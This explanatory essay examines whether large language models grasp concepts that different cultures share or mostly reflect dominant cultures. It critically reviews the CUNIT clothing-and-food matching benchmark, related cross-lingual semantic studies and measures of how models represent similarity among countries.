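# Do large language models capture concepts that cultures share, or mainly the knowledge of dominant cultures?

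## What counts as a shared concept, and how a test could detect one

Brides in the United States often wear a veil. At a traditional Han Chinese wedding, the bride wears a honggaitou, a red cloth that covers her head. The two differ in shape and material, but the bride wears each one at her wedding, and both stand for good fortune. A cheongsam, a Chinese dress that women wear at weddings and other special events, is a weaker match for the veil because it is not specific to brides. *How Well Do LLMs Identify Cultural Unity in Diversity?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests large language models on comparisons like this one. The test bears on whether the models pick up the roles that different cultures share or mainly repeat what the best-documented cultures have written down.

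### Concepts and cultures

A concept is a category that people use to group things, such as "cup", "aunt" or "bridal veil". The boundaries of these categories differ between languages. Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*, give the example of the Danish word "kop", which can correspond to "cup" or "mug" in English.

A shared concept is a role or meaning that several cultures have, even if they express it through different objects or words. The veil and the honggaitou, for example, express the same shared concept. Each is also a culture-specific concept, meaning an object, custom or idea that belongs to one culture, whether or not it has a counterpart elsewhere. Often it has none. Hershcovich and colleagues cite a dataset in which about a quarter of the concepts from a sample of non-Western cultures had no match in WordNet, a large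 database of English words. *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (2025) puts concepts without a counterpart in a separate category, "cultural vacancy".

Culture is harder to define. A rough definition is the way of life that sets one group of people apart from others. Many anthropologists would object that this treats culture as something a group has, rather than something people keep making and arguing over. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to the existing tests of language models, and lists treating countries as cultures among six common faults.

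Experimenters still use a place or a language to stand for a culture because they need a label for each question. Of the 90 studies that *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) covers, 37 used a geographical region, 35 used a language and 17 used both. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) found that 36% of 57 papers used nationality, and it notes that nations are political units with a good deal of cultural variety inside them. The honggaitou, for example, is a Han Chinese custom, but a test that files it under "China" credits it to everyone in the country. A score for China therefore covers only the customs that the test's makers filed under that country. Languages don't correspond neatly to cultures either, since many cultures use English, while the Nordic countries have a fairly uniform culture across several languages.

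Dominant-culture knowledge is knowledge of the cultures that are best represented in a model's training text. Researchers usually have Western or American culture in mind, but Chinese culture would be among the dominant cultures for a model trained mostly on Chinese text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but 12% of those about Ethiopia.

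### How a model could learn the match

A language model learns in two main stages. In pretraining, it predicts enormous amounts of text piece by piece, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, to improve the predictions. Most of what the model can recall about weddings, in any country, comes from this stage. In post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions and answer users by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding the kinds of output that human raters prefer. This stage can also change which of several possible answers the model gives first, so the raters' tastes may affect its answers to questions about culture.

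A model can learn to represent "veil" and "honggaitou" in similar ways if both words often appear near "bride", "wedding" and "luck", even if no sentence in its pretraining data compares the two. The linguist J. R. Firth summarised this idea as "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". But the same mechanism favours whatever people have written about most. Where text about the honggaitou is scarce, or where outsiders wrote most of it, the model learns the word from few contexts or from ones that reflect another culture's associations.

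Models also differ in who can examine them. The developer of a closed model does not publish its weights, so users can reach the model only through the developer's service. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, or open model for short, so researchers can inspect its internals and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. However, published weights do not reveal the training text, and many developers disclose little about it. Researchers therefore have to estimate how well documented a concept is. Li and colleagues, for instance, counted the web pages that a Google search returned.

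### How far meanings match between human languages

Human languages do not line up perfectly either, which limits what we can expect of a model. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared 1,010 everyday concepts in 41 languages. Building on Firth's idea, they used the Wikipedia in each language to compute an embedding for every word, a list of numbers that summarises the contexts in which the word appears. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers and so lie close together.

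Take "beautiful" and its French translation "beau". The researchers found the 100 words on their English list that lie closest to "beautiful" and noted how close each one is. They translated those 100 words into French and noted how close each translation lies to "beau". The correlation between the two sets of numbers is the alignment from English to French. They repeated the procedure starting from French and averaged the two results:

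alignment = ½ × (correlation from English to French + correlation from French to English)

A value of 1 would mean that closeness varies across the two words' neighbours in exactly the same pattern, and a value near 0 would mean that the patterns are unrelated. Here the patterns soon diverge. "Colourful", "love" and "delicate" have similarities of 0.55, 0.53 and 0.51 to "beautiful", while their French translations have similarities of only 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20 to "beau".

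The method is noisy. When the researchers compared English with itself, using two different collections of text, the average alignment was only 0.53. By comparison, words for numbers, periods of time and close relatives scored very well, at 0.49 to 0.84. "Food" scored 0.42 and "dog" 0.37, but "feather" only 0.12. One would expect a different order if concepts simply followed the visible world. Thompson and colleagues think the best-aligned words align so well because they belong to tight systems. For example, once a language uses a base-ten counting system, the relation between five and ten is more or less fixed.

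The researchers took 92 non-linguistic traits, on matters such as subsistence, ritual and marriage, and calculated how many each pair of societies shares. Word meanings aligned better between more similar cultures, even when the researchers controlled for geographical distance and the common history of the languages. The relation was strongest for food and drink (a correlation of 0.29), one of the two categories in the bridal veil test. They found no clear relation for words about motion and emotion.

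The alignment score correlates only moderately with people's ratings of how similar two translations are (0.33 for 201 Dutch–English pairs and 0.29 for 192 Japanese–English pairs), and it describes whole domains better than single words. The concepts also come from dictionaries of northern Eurasian languages, and the researchers chose them because they translate easily, so the list includes nothing like the honggaitou. Still, the study shows that meanings vary with culture even among words that dictionaries treat as equivalent.

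Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, studied the layout of the whole vocabulary as well as each word's nearest neighbours. They used Wikipedia in 35 languages and 38,500 essays that native speakers of those languages wrote for the TOEFL, a test for foreign learners of English. The essays were all in English, so they needed no translation. The researchers sorted words into clusters by meaning and measured the distances between words in each language. For every pair of languages, they then correlated the distances between words in the same cluster, which they call local structure, and separately those between words in different clusters, which they call global structure.

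Languages matched better in local structure than in global structure, with a local correlation that was higher by 0.058 on average in the essays and by 0.038 in Wikipedia. These gaps are small, though the one in the essays was very large relative to the variation between language pairs. As an illustration, the researchers treat "earth" and "sun" as a local pair, and the distance between words about astronomy and words about religion as part of the global structure.

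Lewis and colleagues found that concrete meanings match better across languages than abstract ones, but Thompson and colleagues found no such relation. Lewis and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling. They drew some 10,000 words from across the vocabulary and compared both near and distant words, while Thompson and colleagues compared only the 100 nearest neighbours of words from a fixed list. Both studies found that word meanings are more similar among culturally similar societies. The local–global result suggests that a model could easily learn that a veil goes with brides and weddings, but could still go wrong on how head coverings relate to luck or religion in a particular place.

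### What each answer predicts about a model

If a model has learned the role that the veil and the honggaitou share, its accuracy should depend little on how famous the objects are, provided that it has the basic facts about them. If it mainly has dominant-culture knowledge, its accuracy should fall steadily as concepts become less documented. But no system can match an object it has never come across, so some fall is compatible with either answer. A test can address this by stating in the prompt who uses each object, when and with what meaning. If the model still fails on the obscure objects, missing facts are not the whole explanation. Li and colleagues ran their test both with and without such descriptions.

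Links between two non-dominant cultures are more revealing than links to a dominant one. A model that has learned the shared role should match a Nigerian wedding garment with a Thai one about as well as it matches either with an American one. A model that learned each garment from English-language explanations, as "the Nigerian version of" something Western, has no direct link between the two. It may still match them correctly through the Western item, but this would fail where there is no Western equivalent. A test should therefore include things that Nigeria and Thailand share but the United States lacks.

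A test can also examine a model's cultural default, which is the culture it assumes when the request names none. For example, a model asked for a story about a wedding might dress the bride in white. If models mainly capture the knowledge of dominant cultures, they should default to one or a few well-documented cultures for nearly everyone. A model with a firm grasp of shared concepts could keep the description general or follow the user's clues. Experimenters can vary those clues by using explicit prompts, which name the user's country or culture, or implicit prompts, which give only the language as a hint.

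A model's default answer is limited evidence of what it has learned. A question that names the veil and the honggaitou draws on whatever the model has stored about both. A request for "a wedding" names no culture, so the model is likely to describe the kind of wedding most frequent in its training text. One model can therefore match concepts well across cultures and still write American weddings by default. People show something similar. Lewis and colleagues found that even high-scoring TOEFL essays kept word associations from the writer's first language, which they describe as a "semantic accent".

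### How to read a score

Most of these predictions concern accuracy, which has to be compared with the chance level, the score expected from guessing. That is 50% with two options and 25% with four. Guessing can also score above or below chance by luck. On a two-option test of 700 questions, it will score between about 46% and 54% nineteen times out of twenty, and on 200 questions between about 43% and 57%. A score of 52% on either test is therefore very little evidence that a model is doing better than guessing.

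The other end of the scale is the human baseline, the score people get on the same test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions as the model and with the same instructions and tools. This advice is hard to apply to a test that covers many cultures, because no one grows up in all of them, and someone from Lagos will find different questions easy than someone from Seoul. The baseline of Li and colleagues came from two English-speaking annotators from China who had received a tutorial on the concepts. Their score shows that those two people could do the task, but it is little evidence of how people in general would do.

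Order bias is a preference for an option because of its place in the list. A model that always picks the first of two options will score 100% if the correct answer always comes first, but only 50%, the same as guessing, if the correct answers are split evenly between the two positions. Researchers can check for this bias by asking each question twice with the options swapped and counting how often the model chooses the same concept. A model that always picks the first option will never choose the same concept twice, while a guesser will do so half the time. Li and colleagues ran this check and report the result as "consistency", separately from accuracy.

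The effect of answer order depends on the model and the language. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer through all four positions of a general knowledge test and measured the difference between each model's best and worst accuracy. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the difference reached 56.9 points when the prompt included five worked examples. For GPT-5.2, a large closed model told to think step by step, it was 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese. In a cultural test run in several languages, order bias can therefore look like a gap in knowledge. Models that reason at length before they answer showed almost no order bias, but the GPT-3.5 and LLaMA models in the bridal veil test were not models of this kind.

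## Matching traditional clothing and food across ten countries

The question about the bridal veil is one of 1,425 in a test called CUNIT, which Li and colleagues built from 285 traditional items of clothing and food in ten countries. Each question names one item and two candidates from another country. The model has to choose the candidate that is more like the first item in who uses it, on what occasion and with what significance. The researchers tested three models from 2023: GPT-3.5, a closed model from OpenAI, and LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-7B, two smaller open models from Meta. All three are long out of date, so their scores don't show how well current models would do. The results are still useful because few experiments have tested so directly whether a model can match the roles that objects play in different cultures.

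### From Wikipedia articles to questions

The items come from English Wikipedia's categories for clothing and cuisine by country. Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 pick out the passages in each article about who uses the item, on what occasions, and what it signifies. Twelve annotators from China, India and the United States condensed these passages into short labels, called features, and merged labels with the same meaning, so that "Chinese brides" became "bride". The final list has 98 features for clothing and 66 for food. It includes users such as "monk" and "cowboy/cowgirl", occasions such as "funeral" and "fishing", and meanings such as "modesty" and "rebellion". An item has four or five features on average.

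The similarity of two items is the share of their combined features that they have in common, a measure known as the Jaccard similarity:

similarity(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here |A ∩ B| is the number of features that both items have, and |A ∪ B| is the number that at least one of them has. The result runs from 0 for items with no features in common to 1 for items with identical lists. For example, if the veil had the features "bride", "wedding" and "good luck", and the honggaitou had the same three plus "happiness", they would share three of four features, for a similarity of 3/4. If the cheongsam had four features, of which only "wedding" was on the veil's list, the two lists would contain six different features, and the similarity between the veil and the cheongsam would be 1/6.

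The real lists are slightly different. The veil's list contains "female", "bride", "wedding", "good luck" and "modesty". The honggaitou's list is the same except that it has "happiness" instead of "modesty", and the cheongsam's list contains "female", "wedding" and "China nationalism". The veil and the honggaitou therefore share four of the six distinct features on their two lists (4/6), while the veil and the cheongsam share two of six (2/6).

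In every question, one candidate has a similarity above 0.5 to the first item and the other has a similarity below 0.5. Li and colleagues sorted the questions into three difficulty levels by the gap between the two similarities, with smaller gaps making harder questions. In a hard question, the candidates can differ by only one shared feature. For example, if all three items have five features, a candidate that shares four with the first item scores 4/6, or 0.67, while one that shares three scores 3/7, or 0.43. Overlooking one line in an article can therefore change whether a candidate counts as a match.

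The researchers checked the labels. In a sample of 50 items, GPT-3.5 had found 94% of the relevant material in the articles. Two annotators who listed features separately also agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.94 (1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But both annotators read the same articles, so their agreement shows that they understood the text in the same way. The text may still describe the custom poorly.

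### The scores

The models answered the questions in two settings, one where the prompt listed the features of all three items and one where it gave only their names. One person answered the questions with the features and another without. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with a plain prompt, which just asks the question. Each cell shows the score with features first, then the score without.

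| Questions | Person | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, easy (231) | 100 / 93.5 | 50.1 / 48.3 | 42.0 / 46.1 | 36.8 / 40.0 |
| Clothing, middle (221) | 95.9 / 88.7 | 54.8 / 50.8 | 38.0 / 46.6 | 30.3 / 39.1 |
| Clothing, hard (248) | 79.4 / 66.5 | 46.0 / 48.4 | 40.3 / 46.4 | 37.5 / 40.3 |
| Food, easy (156) | 94.9 / 91.7 | 65.8 / 58.6 | 46.5 / 48.1 | 40.7 / 42.3 |
| Food, middle (230) | 81.7 / 64.4 | 52.3 / 68.8 | 48.3 / 50.2 | 38.5 / 40.7 |
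| Food, hard (339) | 76.7 / 67.6 | 43.7 / 54.2 | 46.9 / 48.5 | 42.6 / 43.7 |

On the easiest clothing questions with features, the person made no mistakes, while GPT-3.5 scored 50.1%, LLaMA-13B 42.0% and LLaMA-7B 36.8%. With 231 questions, a score must exceed about 56% to be good evidence that a model is doing better than guessing. For the other groups of questions, the threshold is between 55% and 58%. Including two further styles of prompt, Li and colleagues report 108 scores for the models. Only ten exceed the threshold, eight from GPT-3.5 and two from LLaMA-13B, and two or three would be expected by chance. The true threshold is probably higher because the questions reuse the same items. Each item appears in 15 questions on average, so a model that misunderstands one garment can lose many points.

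Most differences between the models' scores therefore mean little. The clearest success is GPT-3.5's score of 66% to 67% with all three prompt styles on the easy food questions with features.

Lack of knowledge alone does not explain the scores far below 50%, because a model that guessed would do better. Part of the reason is the answer format. The prompt told the model to reply with both candidates' names and a sign between them, as in "Cheongsam > Bridal veils", and Li and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B was poor at following this format. In one example, a model ranked three items instead of two, placing the honggaitou, the item in the question, between the two candidates. The researchers classed the answer as an error even though the candidates were in the right order. Some of the gap between GPT-3.5 and the LLaMA models is therefore due to differences in following instructions, so the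 comparison is weak evidence about whether closed models know more about culture.

GPT-3.5 beat the person in one cell of the table, scoring 68.8% against 64.4% on food questions of middle difficulty without features. The difference is about ten questions out of 230, which chance could easily explain. With the features in the prompt, GPT-3.5's score on the same questions fell to 52.3%, while the person in that setting scored 81.7%.

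That drop seems to conflict with the researchers' statement that features improved GPT-3.5's accuracy. The effect depends on the category and the prompt. With the three difficulty levels combined, features raised GPT-3.5's score on clothing from 50% to 57% when the prompt included a worked example with reasons, but lowered its score on food from 60% to 51% with the plain prompt.

The setting that shows the features also has a deeper problem, because Li and colleagues calculated the correct answers from those same features. The model only has to compare three short lists, so a short program with no cultural knowledge could score 100%. GPT-3.5's frequent failures at this in 2023 reflect how well it could read and count. The scores without features are better evidence of what the models had learned about the items. With the plain prompt and no features, GPT-3.5 averaged 49% on clothing and 60%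 on food, against 82% and 72% for the person.

### Hidden names, worked examples and answer order

Another version of the test kept the features but replaced the names with "concept A", "concept B" and "concept C", so that a model could use only the features. On the easy food questions with a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 79.3% in this version, compared with 65.8% when given both names and features and 58.6% when given only names. Including the names seems to have lowered its score, perhaps because GPT-3.5 relied on its own associations with a dish even when the prompt contained everything it needed. On the easy clothing questions, it scored 50.1% when given the features, with or without the names.

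LLaMA-13B scored exactly 50.00% on the food questions without names at all three difficulty levels. A model that always chose the answer in the same position would get this score if each question appeared in both orders. Li and colleagues confirm that the two LLaMA models were sensitive to the order of the candidate answers in this version.

In the main test, GPT-3.5 was noticeably more consistent than the LLaMA models when the candidates changed places, and the researchers reasonably conclude that it relied more on the meaning of the question. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and in one of their examples a model chooses the same wrong garment in both orders. A fairly consistent model that scores about 50% must have some stable way of choosing, rather than no idea of similarity, but its choices agree with the labels only half the time. It could be choosing by appearance, for instance,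 or by how often two names occur together.

The other two prompt styles were one-shot, which adds a solved example, and chain-of-thought, which also explains the solution to guide the model's reasoning. Li and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompts generally worked best, especially with features. They raised GPT-3.5's score from 50.1% to 58.4% on easy clothing questions and from 54.8% to 60.8% on medium ones, but lowered it from 43.7% to 36.7% on hard food questions. Without features, chain-of-thought prompts lowered its food score at every difficulty level.

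The example prompts in the appendix may help explain such uneven results. They give the answer before the reasons. A language model writes its output in order, so a model that copied this layout would produce its answer before doing any reasoning.

The solved example has another fault. It compares the jeongjagwan, a hat worn by upper-class Korean men, with two items from ancient Rome: the calceus, a shoe that marked its wearer's rank, and the pileus, a cap that stood for liberty. The solution rightly explains that upper-class men wore both the jeongjagwan and the calceus. In the versions of the prompt that list features, however, the lists above this explanation belong to the wedding items. They describe both the jeongjagwan and the pileus as things that brides wear at weddings for good luck. By these lists the pileus is the better match, but the prompt gives the calceus as the correct answer.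 The mistake may be only in the appendix. If the models saw the same text, the example taught them to ignore the features they were supposed to compare.

A bad example in the prompt cannot fully explain GPT-3.5's low scores on hard food questions. Its lowest score, 24.6%, came on those questions without names and with a chain-of-thought prompt, but it also scored below 50% with features and the plain prompt, which has no example. One possible cause is that the prompt refers to "feature overlap" without mentioning the formula. For example, the first item might have three features, one candidate only two of them, and the other candidate all three plus four others. Someone who counts shared features would choose the second candidate, but the formula gives the first a higher score, 2/3 against 3/7. Such cases cannot be typical, though, because the person who saw the features got 77% of the hard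 food questions right.

### Well-documented and obscure items

Li and colleagues tested whether accuracy falls on less documented items by searching Google for each item together with its country and counting the pages returned. A few items returned a great many pages and most returned few, a pattern known as a long tail. The researchers ranked the questions by the page count of each question's best-documented item, then compared GPT-3.5's accuracy on the top and bottom thirds when the prompt included the features.

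GPT-3.5 did better on the well-documented third for both clothing and food and with every style of prompt, as expected if it mainly captures the knowledge of dominant cultures. Missing facts cannot fully explain the difference, because the prompt supplied the features. The test without names suggests that GPT-3.5 probably did not rely on the listed features alone, and familiar names may have helped it more than unfamiliar ones.

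Other research makes such an effect plausible. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023) identified the people, places and things mentioned in each pretraining document. For each question in several factual quizzes, the researchers then counted the documents that mention both the question's subject and its answer. Accuracy rose with that count, and the study found that the relationship was causal. Larger models learned rare facts better, but the researchers estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to make up for scarce documents.

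The count in CUNIT is much rougher. Search results reflect the web at the time of the search, and a developer may have trained the model on different text. *All Entities are Not Created Equal* (2024), which also uses search-engine indexing to estimate how often a name occurs in pretraining data, tests that estimate in its first experiment. CUNIT also rates each question by its best-documented item, so a question about the honggaitou counts as well documented if it includes the bridal veil, even though the model might fail because it knows too little about the honggaitou. Only questions with three obscure items end up in the bottom third.

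An object can be obscure even if its culture is well documented. Few people today could say what a calceus is, although it comes from ancient Rome, one of the most written-about societies in history. The Japanese kimono is far better known. If GPT-3.5 did worse on the calceus than on the kimono, that would show an effect of the object's fame and count against a simple preference for Western culture. Separating the effects of fame and culture would require comparing equally famous objects from dominant and non-dominant cultures. Li and colleagues did not make this comparison, so their result supports the narrower claim that GPT-3.5 matched famous objects better than obscure ones.

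### Eastern and Western items

The researchers came closer to comparing cultures when they divided the countries into Eastern and Western groups and compared GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions within each group and questions that mixed the two. A model with mainly Western knowledge should do best when all the items are Western and worst when all are Eastern.

The results do not show this pattern. With features in the prompt, GPT-3.5's median accuracy was higher on questions that crossed between East and West than on questions within a group, but those scores also varied more. Without features, there was no clear difference. Li and colleagues conclude that geographical and cultural closeness has only a weak influence on the model.

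This is weak evidence against the view that GPT-3.5 mainly captures the knowledge of dominant cultures, because most of its scores without features were so close to 50% that a difference could hardly have shown. The division is also crude, since neither Nigeria nor Mexico fits well on either side, and the researchers do not say where they placed them.

Matches between Nigeria and Thailand would be more revealing, but the researchers report no separate score for this pair. CUNIT has only nine items from Nigeria and seven from Thailand, so a score would depend heavily on a few garments and dishes.

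### The two people in the comparison

The gap between people and models is the largest effect in the study, but the human scores come from the two annotators from China. One saw the features and the other did not, so each human score in the table comes from a single person. For example, the drop from 79.4% to 66.5% on hard clothing questions without features could be due to the missing features or the change of annotator.

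The annotators took a tutorial, so the setting without features compares a model that sees only a name with a person who has recently studied the subject. Li and colleagues call the human score an upper bound, which describes it better than "human performance". People without the tutorial would probably have done worse, since few would know both a Nigerian cloth and a Korean hat.

The two annotators were from China and, as one would expect, were more accurate on items from Eastern countries. Two Italians or two Nigerians might have produced a different pattern, and perhaps a different average accuracy.

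Later tests have involved people in more reliable ways. *CulturalBench* (2025), which tests knowledge about individual cultures, had five annotators check each question. People scored 92.4%, while the best models of the time scored between 28.7% and 61.5% on its hard version. The models had particular trouble with questions that have several correct answers, such as which utensils Chinese people usually use, because they tended to choose only one.

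*Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) uses cultural consensus theory instead of a fixed answer key. This method infers a group's shared answers from how its members agree and disagree. The study analysed the responses of ten models together with those of people from each culture, on subjects such as economic values and happiness. Every respondent, human or model, received a score for how closely their answers followed the consensus. A model can then be compared with the whole range of people in a culture, including those far from the consensus. The same approach could work for weddings and food if enough people from each country took part.

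### Whose descriptions count as correct

The human baseline is fairly easy to fix. The labels are harder to fix because they come from English Wikipedia. For many of the ten countries, the correct answer therefore depends on how a foreign-language encyclopedia describes a custom. A model that learned about Thai clothing from English descriptions would have an advantage over one that learned about it from Thai sources. Good scores on CUNIT could thus reflect dominant-culture knowledge, which the test should distinguish from a grasp of shared concepts.

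The selection of items also favours well-documented countries. The researchers kept only items with fairly detailed articles and dropped any item whose features all fell under one of the three headings. They kept 29 of the 560 items in Wikipedia's categories for India and 11 of 274 for Mexico, but 55 of 259 for Italy and 49 of 162 for the United States. Of the 115 items in the category for Thai cuisine, they kept two. As a result, Italy and the United States supply 104 of the 285 items, and almost half of the food.

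Li and colleagues left out South America because Wikipedia had too few suitable items, and none of their ten countries is in the Middle East or North Africa. Models did worst on *CulturalBench* in these three regions. By choosing countries that Wikipedia covers well, the researchers probably excluded some of the places where a lack of documentation does the most harm. Any effect of documentation found in CUNIT may therefore be an underestimate.

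CUNIT also lists both the isiagu, a top that Igbo men wear, and aso oke, a cloth that Yoruba weavers make, under Nigeria. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) instead studies only the Igbo. The researchers explicitly reject templates from outside and built their test from knowledge that Igbo community members had verified in six areas of life. They tested eight models and graded the answers on accuracy, richness of description and practical language skills. A test like this has much better grounds for its answers, but it cannot show whether a model can match an Igbo custom with a Thai one. That would require collecting comparable knowledge from both communities.

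Even if the features were accurate, the formula would still have a problem. Some features belong to only one culture, such as "Thanksgiving", "Lantern Festival" and "Day of Dead". In an invented example, American roast turkey has the features "Thanksgiving", "gratitude" and "reunion", and Chinese rice balls have "Lantern Festival", "happiness" and "reunion". Both dishes bring families together at a yearly festival, but their similarity is only 0.2, one shared feature out of five, because the festivals have different names. Adding the general feature "festival" to both lists would raise it to 2/6. The similarity of two items therefore depends on how broadly the annotators described them, and narrow descriptions hide the shared roles that the test is about.

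The formula also gives every feature the same weight. The shared feature "female" adds as much to the score for the veil and the cheongsam as "bride" adds to the score for the veil and the honggaitou, although far more garments are for women than for brides. A person comparing the three would be unlikely to treat the two features as equally important.

### Newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of CUNIT on newer models. Current models would very likely do far better when the prompt lists the features, since comparing short lists is easy for them. We can't predict from the old scores how they would do when given only the names, which is a more interesting question.

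The most similar recent study is *CCU-Bench* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 models on symbols from China, Japan and Mexico. Its 3,029 questions cover three abilities: understanding a symbol within its own culture, matching symbols between cultures, and recognising where the meanings of symbols conflict. The models averaged 57.8% overall and did worst on matching. Because the questions come in five formats, this average cannot be compared with a chance level of 50% or with the scores in CUNIT.

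Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the models' errors to gaps in cultural knowledge, misread intentions and weak reasoning about conflicts between cultures, rather than to trouble following instructions. The low matching scores are therefore more informative than those of the LLaMA models in CUNIT, where the format and order of the answers caused some of the failures.

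## Patterns of similarity among 170 countries

CUNIT and CCU-Bench each test a few objects or symbols at a time. A model could fail on a particular dish and still capture the fact that Peruvian food is more like Bolivian food than Finnish food, or that currencies differ between countries far more than house numbers do. This broader knowledge could help it with a culture that rarely appears in its training data. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tests eight models for this knowledge on nine subjects and 170 countries.

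### Knowing how cultures vary

In people, meta-cultural competence is the ability to notice cultural differences and learn about an unfamiliar culture quickly. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) argue in *Meta-Cultural Competence* that language models need this ability more than they need further facts. A culture can be as small as the dog lovers of one city, so any test of facts will leave out most cultures, and a good score shows only that a model knows the cultures it covers.

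The argument starts from an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns to imitate the messages of two pairs of friends without understanding them, then cuts the cable and answers in the friends' place. Later a third pair arrives, with its own history and way of talking. If the octopus answers them in the style of the others, they will soon find its replies incoherent. It would do better to notice that the pattern has changed, keep the conversation going and learn the new one from as few messages as possible.

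For an AI system in the octopus's position, Saha and colleagues want the model to have variational awareness, a sense of how much the answer to a question differs between cultures. They also want the product around the model to be able to tell users what information about their culture it lacks and ask them for it, which they call explication and negotiation.

Driving is their example of variational awareness. About two thirds of countries drive on the right and one third on the left. A model should therefore be unsure of the answer if the question names no country, and much surer once it does. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

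entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each answer, and the sum runs over all the answers. With two answers, entropy is 1 if both are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. The entropy of driving rules is 0.92 across the world and 0 within any single country.

Saha and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with 25 questions. They asked each question without a country and then about China, India, Iran, Kenya and the United States. Naming the country made the model's answers more certain on only 48% of the questions for India and for the United States, 40% for China and for Kenya, and 24% for Iran. On average, entropy fell slightly when the question named the United States (by 0.09) and rose for the other four countries, most for Iran (by 0.29). With so few questions, only the rise for Iran is too large to attribute to chance.

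The model was no more accurate about countries where it was more confident. It answered 36% of the questions about the United States correctly and 44% of those about Iran. The measure scores a confident mistake as highly as a confident right answer, so it can't replace a test of facts. People still need correct facts, such as which side of the road to drive on in Kenya. Saha and colleagues accept that collecting more facts may be practical for now, but doubt that it can keep up with the number of cultures and how fast they change.

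### From answers to a map of countries

The ICML paper moves from single questions to whole subjects, which the researchers call domains. In each domain, they asked a model the same question about all 170 countries. They recorded the probability it gave to every answer on an exhaustive list, rather than its written reply. Each country therefore has a row of probabilities, and two countries are similar if the same answers are relatively likely in both rows.

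In a related study, Riabi, Saha and Choudhury (2026, *The Anthropology of Food*) scored this similarity by multiplying the two countries' probabilities for each answer and adding up the products. For example, if a model gives one country 60% rice and 40% bread, and another 50% rice and 50% noodles, the similarity is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

The scores for all pairs of countries form a square table, or matrix. Its eigenvalues show how much of the total similarity each independent pattern accounts for. If nearly all countries follow one pattern, the first eigenvalue is large and the others are small. The ICML paper summarizes the eigenvalues with two measures.

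Effective rank is roughly the number of distinct patterns. In the standard definition, which *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) credits to Roy and Vetterli, p₁, p₂ and so on are the eigenvalues divided by their sum:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The part in brackets is the entropy again, but with natural logarithms, and the exponential turns it back into a count. An alternative is to count the eigenvalues above some cutoff, but the result would depend on the cutoff. *It's the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026), a study of brain connectivity, uses effective rank for this reason.

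The spectral gap ratio measures how far countries agree. MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from the researchers' university in Abu Dhabi, describes it as high when all countries look alike and low when each goes its own way. A simple formula that behaves like this compares the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, with the next largest, λ₂:

gap ratio = (λ₁ − λ₂) / λ₁

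The table shows both formulas applied to an invented world of four countries. In the first three rows, the model gives a single answer a probability of 1 for each country, so any two countries have a similarity of either 1 or 0.

| The model's answers | Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Gap ratio | Similar real domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same for all four countries | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | House numbers |
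| Different for all four | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 | Currency |
| One answer for two countries, another for the other two | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | Religion |
| For each country, 50% rice and 50% a dish of its own | 1.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.9 | 0.8 | Food |

Currency and religion have the same gap ratio here because neither has a single dominant pattern. Their effective ranks differ, and the difference grows with the number of countries. Among 170 countries, five equal religious blocs would give an effective rank of 5, while 170 separate currencies would give 170. Food scores fairly high on both measures because the countries share a staple but each also has its own foods.

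The gap ratio also depends on the size of the blocs. If three of the four countries shared a religion and the fourth had another, the eigenvalues would be 3, 1, 0 and 0, and the gap ratio would be 0.67. A high ratio can therefore result from one large bloc, even when the blocs have nothing in common.

Multiplying probabilities has a drawback too, because the result reflects the model's confidence as well as the overlap. If a model gives each of the same ten dishes a probability of 0.1 for two countries, their rows are identical but their similarity is only 0.1. Countries that a model has little information about can therefore look unlike all others, unless the researchers rescale the rows first.

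### What people expected to vary

To set a human standard for scoring the models, the researchers recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website for paid research, five from each of 16 world regions. Each person ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary from country to country. The researchers piloted the survey twice and discarded responses that failed attention checks. People ranked house numbers and convenient foods among the domains they expected to vary least, and currency and national dishes among those they expected to vary most.

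The ranking reflects participants' beliefs about variation, which may be wrong. No one knows what people eat in all 170 countries, and if most participants shared a misconception, a model would score lower for answering correctly. Five people are also too few to represent a world region.

Researchers can measure variation more directly by comparing the answers people give in different countries. *BLEnD* (2024), a test of everyday knowledge, counted the words that answers from different places had in common. The overlap was largest between Indonesia and its province of West Java, between the United States and the United Kingdom, and between Spain and Mexico. It was smallest between northern Nigeria and each of Greece, Ethiopia and South Korea. Researchers could use overlaps like these to check whether a model represents the right countries as similar, which they cannot do with a ranking of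 domains.

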